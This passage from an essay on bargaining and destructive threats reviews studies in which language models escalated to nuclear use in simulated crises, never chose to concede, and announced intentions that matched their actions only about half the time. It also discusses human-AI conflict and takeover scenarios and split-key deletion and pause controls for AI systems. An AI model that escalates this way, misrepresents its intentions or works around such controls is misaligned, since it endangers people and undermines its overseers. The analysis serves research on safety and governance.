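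Some models gave up points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others maximised their own score. However, the instructions presented the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so winning was a reasonable interpretation of the task.

### Language models in the ultimatum game

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran the ultimatum game 100 times with each of several models. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The table shows the average smallest share each model would accept, and the value of a this implies if spite was the only motive.

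| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10% (a = 0.11) | 7% (a = 0.07) |
| Google | 9% (a = 0.10) | 8% (a = 0.08) |
| DeepSeek | 10% (a = 0.11) | 22% (a = 0.28) |

Most of these models were softer than the people in earlier experiments, and any two of them could easily have reached a deal.

Spite or revenge is also an unlikely motive, at least for OpenAI's GPT-4o, given how it behaved in other games. It paid to punish players who had cheated somebody else in 98 of 100 trials, but punished those who had cheated GPT-4o itself in only 13. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, punished less in both cases, while reasoning had mixed effects in other companies' models. All these models were several generations old by late 2026.

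A model's minimum acceptable share also depends on its instructions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites several studies in which language models rejected low offers unless told to act as pure maximisers, though the results varied with the model and the wording. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that models prioritise emotion over cost when they punish unfairness. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, like people, rejected unfair offers more often when prompted to be "sad" or "disgusted" before playing.

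But the ultimatum game is so famous that models may just be repeating what they have read about it, as *Sparks of Rationality* acknowledges. An agent that refuses 10% of a small sum in a textbook game may behave differently in a negotiation that nobody has written about.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models under much more pressure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The model that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5% to 15% chance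 of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had chosen.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached strategic nuclear threats. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly, and the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

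GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. In another game, Gemini threatened to destroy the other side's cities and declared that "we either win together or perish together".

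Taken literally, that declaration implies a positive d. But a model in a game has the same reason to exaggerate as a government, and Gemini's announcements matched its actions only about half the time. The nuclear strikes also don't show that any model preferred destruction to losing, because a strike could win the game under Payne's rules. A player that ran a 15% risk of all-out war for otherwise certain victory would need a d of only about −5.7. Gemini's deliberate choice came in a scenario about fear of a first strike, where a player that expects to be attacked anyway has a reason to strike first.

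The refusal to concede is harder to dismiss, though the design encouraged it. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so conceding offered nothing except a chance of calm. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again, and the profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

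Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games are evidence about language models but provide little evidence of how people would behave. They suggest that the results reflect the text the models learned from. Writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats, commitment and resolve, with much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. If this explanation is right, a model could learn to bargain stubbornly by imitation even if very few of the people it learned from were stubborn in practice.

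A much larger study found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. These were single decisions, so no model faced a position that worsened over 20 turns. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but they used different versions of Claude and Gemini, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

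Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had models decide whether to launch in the last round of a fixed crisis, and varied only the language of the instructions. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when instructed in Japanese than in English.

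In the bargaining model, each actor has a single d, even if its rival doesn't know its value. A language model whose answer changes from one run to the next may have no stable d. Its rival could test a copy a hundred times and still be unsure what it would do in the real negotiation.

### Would legal rights make peace rational?

If AI systems do acquire their own goals, there will be ways besides training to influence whether they fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

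Suppose that leaving each other alone is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 5, suffering one is worth 0, and attacking each other simultaneously is worth 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). So both attack and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by leaving each other alone.

Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. These rights would let humans and AI systems make many small trades over a long time. If future trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 7, and a surprise attack is worth 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, so they would also need some trust. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer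 needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little alone because it creates no gains from trade.

The argument depends on each side continuing to need the other. If AI systems could eventually do nearly everything humans do, and more cheaply, trade with humans might add only 1 to the value of peace. Peace would then be worth 4 to the AI system, and attacking would again be better. Mohseni's paper on human-AI mutualism likewise argues that such arrangements are unstable when one side is much more capable. This is the commitment problem again, since an AI system that respects human property this year can't easily prove that it will still do so once it no longer benefits.

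Legal rights could still help during the period when both sides have something to offer. They might also reassure an AI system that expected humans to delete it, much as a security guarantee reassures a frightened state. They would not satisfy a system that wanted humans to lose as an end in itself.

### How a surrogate goal works

Another proposal accepts that some threats will be made and carried out, and tries to make them harmless. A surrogate goal is a goal added to an AI agent so that others aim their threats at something its owner doesn't care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business if he stays. An AI agent decides for Bob whether to leave.

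Before Alice makes any threat, Bob tells his agent to treat her burning $100 of her own money as seriously as her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out the threat would cost her the same, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in, so she loses no bargaining power. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have before. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

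The same idea might apply to a contest over AI. A state's negotiating agent could take a rival destroying its own chips as seriously as an attack on the state's data centre. If the talks failed, the rival would destroy some of its own chips and the data centre would survive.

For this to work, Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burned money. She also needs a reason to switch, because if the agent responds to both threats in exactly the same way, she may as well threaten the advertisements. Bob could make his agent care slightly more about burned money than about the advertisements. Or he could make it less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but this could hurt him if Alice ignored the surrogate goal or didn't understand it.

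A surrogate goal, unlike a commitment to ignore all threats, leaves Alice's bargaining position intact, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to work out what she would consider a fair settlement.

### Safe Pareto improvements and simulated conflict

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves no party worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda sets out plans to study these improvements. The agenda's other main example is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

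The agenda also describes a less complete version. Two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands an even split. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands are incompatible, so B will set off the device unless something changes. Each could adopt a program that makes the same demand but adds a fallback. If both have such a program and still can't agree, both will try to take over without using the device. This removes the worst outcome without either system lowering its demand.

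Whether this is an improvement depends on how each party values destruction. If d is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, and the winner of a simulated war gets full control, both gain as long as A's chance of winning is between 30% and 80%. For the deadlocked pair, with d at 0.7 and 0.5, a simulated war would help no more than a lottery. Simulated conflict therefore helps parties who misjudge each other or commit to clashing demands, but not parties who have no bargaining range.

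The loser also has to accept the result, which is the same difficulty as with a lottery. The agenda is mainly about AI systems that can make binding commitments. Such commitments could solve this problem if each side could check that the other was bound. Human rivals have occasionally replaced a battle with something less destructive, such as single combat between champions, but they had no guarantee that the losing army would go home.

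### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced directory listing. In the ordinary version it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They tested whether a model would give in equally often to both threats.

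They tried four methods:

- The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure first asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then had it translate that threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the translation. Each step was a separate conversation, so the model that made the decision did not know the real threat was harmless.
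- The last method was the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested for side effects with 1,216 situations in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A good surrogate goal should make no difference there, since Bob doesn't want his agent to spend time saving other people's money. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when it didn't. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability, partly because they refused more questions.

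The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. Newer models follow complicated instructions much better, so the simple prompt might now work well enough. In early trials, some of the old models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to correct this before testing.

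More importantly, the experiments tested only Bob's side. No model played Alice, so the results don't show whether a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and target it. Bob's agent was also limited to giving in or refusing. In a real dispute, it might respond to negative advertisements with positive ones, but there is no obvious equivalent response when someone burns money.

### Why rivals might not adopt them

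An improvement that helps everyone can still fail if each party suspects that the others will exploit it. Suppose A and B agree to simulate their wars, so that a failed negotiation is worth 0.3 to A instead of −4. In the earlier example, each party could lock in a demand for 60%, and a party that waited got only 40% if the other locked in. A should now lock in whenever B's chance of doing so is below 50%, whereas the limit was 2.2% when failure was worth −4. A would be more willing to demand 60% because failure would hurt it less, just as an insured driver may take less care.

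The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join only if joining does not lead the others to raise their demands. One possible test is whether A demands the same share as it would have if B had refused to take part. A stricter test is whether A demands the same share as it would have if it had known beforehand that B would refuse. An agent that always demands 60% because it expects simulated conflict to be available, but would otherwise have demanded 50%, passes the first test and fails the second. The agenda leaves open which test rivals would insist on.

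Either test is hard to verify, because B has to know what A would have done in a situation that never arose. B might be able to inspect A's program, but a program can be too complex to predict, and A may have chosen it with simulated conflict in mind. A surrogate goal could be easier to check if B only had to confirm that A had changed its agent's goals and then left all the bargaining to the agent. The agenda lists this as an open question. Even that check would be difficult with current language models, because their answers vary with the wording.

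The parties may also propose incompatible improvements. A might want a simulated war because it has the stronger army, while B would rather toss a coin. They then have to bargain over how to avoid the damage from failed bargaining. The agenda cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which shows that agents can avoid this problem if each offers a range of fallback outcomes, none of them better for the other side than having its own demand met in full. But the proof assumes that the agents commit independently of each other and don't expect agents who reject this approach to bargain harder against those who adopt it.

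Timing is another problem, because an agent that has already locked in a crude threat may be unable to add a fallback later. A surrogate goal probably has to come before any demands, so that the agent setting the demands has something to lose if they fail. If Bob sets his demands before adding the surrogate goal, he can be reckless, knowing that any threat against him will be harmless.

Sensible safety rules could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. A developer might forbid its system to change its values without human approval. The agenda points out that this would block a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask, and suggests an exception for such cases. It describes the added risk as small, but a developer might reasonably disagree, because the system could try to use the same exception to change its values for some other reason.

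The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models make or recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements. It may use Payne's nuclear game for these tests. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

### A threatener who wants real harm

The example of Alice and Bob assumes that Alice has no interest in hurting Bob except to get her way. If she is spiteful, burning money is a poor substitute for running advertisements that damage his business.

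Suppose that Bob's departure is worth $200 to Alice and that his agent gives in half the time. The advertisements would cost her $100 and do Bob $300 of harm, and she values each dollar of that harm at a. The table shows what each threat is worth to her on average. (It leaves out any pleasure she takes in Bob's departure, which is the same in both cases.)

| Alice's a | Threatening advertisements | Threatening to burn $100 |
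|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.2 | $80 | $50 |
| 0.5 | $125 | $50 |

If a is 0.2, Alice would refuse the substitute unless Bob made it cheaper for her. If his agent took a threat to burn $40 as seriously as the advertisements, the surrogate threat would also be worth $80 to her. The research agenda allows for a similar discount when threateners doubt that the agent will respond as promised. But Bob can't easily tell who is spiteful, so people with no spite would get the same discount. Threatening Bob would then be worth $80 to them instead of $50, so he should expect more threats.

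Once a exceeds one-third, the harm to Bob is worth more to Alice than the $100 it costs her. She would run the advertisements even if she gained nothing from his departure, which makes her threat a warning in Schelling's sense. She would then reject any harmless substitute, even a free one. If a is 0.5, she would accept a free substitute only if it did Bob at least $100 of harm. Bob would still be better off than if he lost $300, but he would be letting people threaten him at no cost to themselves.

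Motives for destruction other than spite cause the same difficulty. If an actor wants to wreck an AI project because it fears what the winner would do with the AI, burning money instead would not make the actor safer, so it would refuse the substitute.

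## Institutions that make destruction less attractive

A surrogate goal redirects a threat without changing why anyone makes it. Institutions can do more by lowering an actor's d, making the prize harder to destroy, slowing changes in power, reducing what an actor gains from a threat, or helping two sides find a deal they would both accept. But a design that works well against one motive can be useless or harmful against another.

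### Making defeat bearable

In the first section's deadlock, d was 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, so no deal was possible. If A's d comes from fear, and B offers a guarantee that lowers it to 0.4, both sides would accept any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.5 of control. The Nash solution gives A 0.45.

This range is so narrow that no deal is possible if the guarantee leaves B worse off by the equivalent of more than 0.1 of control. A also has to believe the guarantee. In the formula for fear, a d of 0.7 means that A expects a harm of 2.33 from losing, and a d of 0.4 means 0.67. A deal becomes possible only once the expected harm falls to 1, so A must be at least 80% sure that B will keep its word.

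The guarantee also has to address what the particular actor fears. A share of AI's profits would reassure a state that expects to become poor, but not a leader who expects to go to prison. A veto over military uses of AI might help a state that fears attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay MIRI published under its author's own name, suggests that future work on deterrence should consider assurances and benefit-sharing alongside threats.

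Much of the evidence on guarantees comes from civil wars, where a side that disarms has to live alongside its former enemy. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20% of civil wars. Negotiations to end civil wars usually failed without an outside power to enforce the terms, but always succeeded when one agreed to do so, whatever the two sides had been fighting over.

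Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases and still cut the risk of another war by more than half. This is evidence, at least for peacekeeping, against the possibility that outside powers prefer to guarantee agreements that would have lasted anyway.

The evidence for power-sharing is more mixed. In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 negotiated settlements of civil wars between 1945 and 1998. Peace tended to last longer when a settlement divided more kinds of power (political, territorial, military and economic). But only one settlement divided no power, so there was almost nothing to compare the others with. They also recorded what the parties had promised, which may differ from what they did. In *From Words to Deeds* (2008), Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson studied what the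 parties carried out, using more than 80 agreements. Peace lasted longer where the parties had shared military or territorial power, but sharing seats in government made no clear difference.

For a joint AI project, this is another reason to prefer a physical key or a separate copy of the model to a seat on the board, since a key or a copy is more like command of one's own troops.

A guarantor can also leave. In 1993 the Rwandan government and a rebel army agreed to share power, and the United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers. Hutu extremists, who stood to lose from the deal, began the genocide in April 1994 and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the force to a few hundred. The United States and China have no stronger power to act as guarantor between them, so their guarantees would have to rest on things each side physically holds.

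### Making the prize harder to destroy

Backup copies and dispersed data centres reduce the probability, s, that an attempt at destruction will succeed. Suppose that B takes full control if the attempt fails. For the deadlocked pair, failed talks are then worth 0.7s to A and 0.5s + (1 − s) to B. These values add up to 1 + 0.2s, which is more than 1 whenever s is above 0, so these measures make destruction less likely but do not produce a settlement. If s is 0.5, for example, A still tries to destroy the prize and has an even chance of succeeding.

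Where a deal was already possible, dispersal makes the terms worse for the side that relies on the threat. If d is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, the Nash solution gives A 0.55s of control, so A's share falls from 0.55 to about 0.28 if s falls from 1 to 0.5. A also knows that B can treat it worse once B has less to fear. If this doubles the harm A expects from losing, from 0.43 to 0.86, A's d rises from 0.3 to 0.46. A might also act before the backups are ready, so B should offer protection before it weakens A's threat.

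A trained model is a set of files, so it is easy to back up, but every copy gives thieves another target. Data centres are expensive to duplicate, and scattering them makes it harder for a rival to check what a country has. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build them far from cities. This would not protect the machines, but it would limit civilian deaths if a rival attacked, and so make a wider war less likely.

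An organisation can also split the authority to give a ruinous order. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to divide a key among several people so that any group of at least a chosen size can use it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose five people hold parts of the key that deletes a model, and any three can use it. If each independently has a 20% chance of going along with a reckless order, at least three will do so only about 6% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of supporting a justified order, the deletion will go ahead about 99% of the time.

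These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. If the leader picks five loyal friends, or all five panic at the same news, splitting the decision does little good. In Germany in 1945, by contrast, many of those who refused to carry out demolitions had their own reasons to want the factories intact. Which decision an organisation splits also matters. American rules protect against a rogue crew by requiring at least two people to carry out a nuclear launch, but a reckless president could still order one alone.

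When authority over an AI system is split, getting several keyholders to agree takes time that an operator may not have if the system is behaving dangerously. One solution is to let any one keyholder pause the system but require several to delete it. Pausing a system that runs a hospital or an air defence network can still do damage, though its operators can usually reverse the pause.

### Preventing sudden shifts in power

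In the worked example on preventive war, B had a reason to attack if it thought its position had more than about a 21% chance of collapsing. Inspections could lower B's estimate of that chance, as long as its rival really was holding back.

Some inspection work was already possible in 2026. Satellites could find large data centres, and inspectors on site could count the chips and measure how much electricity they used. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and use features that show where a chip is. In late 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can help customers locate their chips. Its recent data-centre chips can also provide cryptographic proof that they are genuine and running approved firmware.

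Verifying what the chips are computing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would then rerun small parts of it to check that the record matched the fingerprints. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If one chip in 20 had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, however large the data centre was.

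Rival governments are not known to have used such a system on each other, and it would work only for chips that the inspectors knew about. It would also need regular updates as training became more efficient. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell to a sixth of its previous level each year, then after two years a project within a fixed limit could do what once took 36 times as much computing. Inspections might also reveal trade secrets or show a saboteur where to strike.

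Even good inspections don't settle who should give up power first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Each side was asking the other to trust it during the transition, when the danger was greatest.

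A staged handover reduces how much trust each side needs at any one time. Suppose B gives up its power to destroy in ten steps, and at each step A hands over chips and keys worth 0.03 of control, which A cannot take back. If A cheats after the sixth step, B still has 0.18 of control and some of its power to destroy, and has lost at most one step's worth. But some threats don't shrink in proportion. A saboteur with one hidden way into a data centre may be as dangerous as one with ten, and A could not tell whether B had given up the last one.

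Northern Ireland shows how slow disarmament can be. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 called on paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) put its first weapons beyond use in October 2001 and finished in September 2005, under the supervision of an independent commission. Meanwhile, disputes over disarmament helped bring down the power-sharing government. The peace mostly held over those seven years, but AI might change the balance of power several times in a period that long.

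Joint projects avoid a handover by making each side depend on the other from the start. On the International Space Station, the American side supplies much of the electricity and the Russian side most of the propulsion. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the head of its space agency hinted that the station might crash without Russian help, but both countries kept operating it. That is encouraging, although neither country expected to dominate the other through the station.

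### Making threats unprofitable

Suppose A and B share control evenly, and A can commit to destroying the prize unless B gives A a 0.8 share. If B gives in with probability p and A values destruction at d, the threat is worth 0.8p + d(1 − p) to A, compared with 0.5 if A makes no threat.

| A's d | The threat pays if B's chance of giving in is above |
|---|---|
| −4 | 94% |
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
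| 0.6 | Pays even if B never gives in |

If A believes that B will never give in, A has no reason to make the threat in any of the first three cases. In the last case, A prefers destruction even to an equal split, so B's refusal cannot deter it. And if A is already committed to carrying out the threat when it learns of B's policy, B's refusal leads to the disaster.

Research on kidnapping provides some evidence about refusing concessions. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, estimates that kidnappers' success in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries.

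Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between Western governments' willingness to pay and how often kidnappers took their citizens. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union went free, but only 25% of Americans did. The comparison can't fully account for how many people from each country work in dangerous places, or for kidnappers who want to kill Americans for political reasons. Both studies' results could be true if kidnappers seize foreigners without knowing their nationality. Each ransom would then encourage the kidnapping of foreigners in general, while the country that refused to pay would suffer the most deaths.

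Bans on paying ransom are also hard to enforce. A 1991 Italian law let prosecutors freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family. Kidnappings fell, but they had been falling since the late 1970s, and the law gave families a reason not to report them. In 2013 G8 leaders rejected ransom payments to terrorists, although several European governments had been paying through intermediaries. A government facing the loss of a leading AI system would be under far more pressure to make an exception.

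Courts can make a threat unprofitable by cancelling it. In American company law, the leading case on takeover defences is *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). When Mesa tried to buy the oil company Unocal, Unocal's board offered to buy back shares at a high price from everyone except Mesa, which would have loaded the company with debt. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this, but required directors who use such defences to show that they had reasonable grounds to see a danger to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to that danger. In *Unitrin* (1995), the court added that a defence must not be coercive or make a takeover impossible.

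Delaware's courts have also cancelled commitments. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), a board facing a takeover had adopted a rule that would stop any newly elected board from removing one of the company's main defences for six months. The court struck the rule down because it took away powers that the new directors would need. If a board tries to give up its ability to back down, a court may therefore restore that ability, and a bidder who expects this has less reason to give way.

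The *Unocal* test would probably prevent a board from wrecking a healthy AI company just to spite a buyer. It is less clear how courts would treat a board that said the buyer would use the technology dangerously. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' interests against a public purpose, and courts have little experience with takeover fights over such companies. The test also does not stop employees from leaving. A Delaware court needs weeks even when it moves quickly, whereas the crisis at OpenAI took five days.

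### Keeping talks open

A mediator can find a deal that two suspicious sides would miss. The mediator can propose a single division, ask each side privately whether it accepts, and announce the answer only if both agree. Neither side can improve the terms by exaggerating its minimum acceptable share, unless it expects a second, better proposal. If the mediator asked each side for that minimum and split the difference, both would exaggerate. The mediator might still guess wrong. For the pair whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.5, a proposal of 0.55 would fail even though other deals were possible.

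Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) found that mediation helps calm crises in the short run but can make them more likely to recur. Mediation can create another form of the commitment problem, because a mediator who uses money or threats to get an agreement may later lose interest and leave the two sides with terms they no longer like.

Keeping parts of a deal out of public view can make it acceptable to a leader who fears looking defeated. Kennedy kept secret his concession to remove American missiles from Turkey. The IRA refused to allow photographs of its last disarmament because it would have found them humiliating, so two clergymen witnessed it instead. But such terms also give doubters less evidence that the other side has complied.

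The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline helps only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

In 2026 the two countries began to build something similar for AI. During President Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first talks took place in September, when Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that officials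 discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

After the leaders met in Washington later that month, both governments committed in writing to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same, though the White House used its preferred term, "super intelligence", where China used "AI". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

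Neither text defined an incident. By mid-November the two governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

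Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the best-known result on television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control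 decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the agreement.

The channel could still be valuable if a runaway AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, because a quick warning might stop the victim from treating the attack as an act of war. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, though repeated contact between officials would make such a lie somewhat harder to sustain.

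But these talks do little to reduce the fear of losing the race. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. China can expect more warning of accidents, but the United States has not promised anything about how it would use a decisive advantage.

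### When a concession calms and when it rewards

Concessions can calm a frightened actor but reward an extortionist, and the two may make identical demands. In *The Hidden Costs of Power-Sharing* (2005), Denis Tull and Andreas Mehler argue that when power-sharing deals reward African rebels with government posts, other groups learn that violence is a way into office.

Suppose A threatens to destroy the prize, and B can either refuse or offer A a guarantee and 0.45 of control. A will accept the offer whether it is frightened or an extortionist. If B refuses, a frightened A destroys everything, while an extortionist backs down and leaves B with full control. When B's payoff from destruction, d, is −4, B does better by making the offer if there is more than a 9% chance that A is frightened. That threshold rises to 18% if the offer would also attract a second extortionist who wins another 0.45.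 When d is 0.5, the threshold is 90% even without a second demand. The side that most fears disaster should therefore be quickest to offer terms, which also makes it the most attractive target for extortion.

B can reduce the reward for making threats by offering A a better guarantee and a smaller share. A guarantee that removed all of A's fear would lower its d to 0, and B would then need to offer only what A could have had without the threat. An extortionist would gain only a promise of safety it didn't need. Offering everyone the same protections before anyone makes a threat also helps. B can then refuse to add to them under pressure, as long as a court or arbitrator will hear anyone whose fears the original terms overlooked.

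| Motive | Designs that suit it | What can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the winner | Guarantees, vetoes, inspections, staged handovers | Removing the actor's threat without protecting it |
| Punishment of unfairness | Fair procedures, court review, an apology | Refusing to hear the complaint |
| Principle | Symbolic concessions, or restraint by both sides | Offering money |
| Spite | Backups and split authority | Relying on a harmless substitute for the threat |
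| Extortion by an ordinary actor | Refusal rules, court review | Paying, especially in secret |

If B doesn't know A's motive, it can start with measures that are useful whatever the motive is. It can back up its own systems, require several people to approve irreversible orders, and keep a communication channel open with A. It should also offer A protection at the same time, in case A is frightened and sees the backups as preparation for an attack.

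B can then offer better protection without a larger share and see how A responds. A frightened actor is likely to argue about inspectors, keys and what happens if B breaks its word, while an extortionist is more likely to ask for a larger share. Some extortionists will recognize the test and pretend to care about inspectors, but while they do, B is bargaining over protections that require it to give up relatively little.
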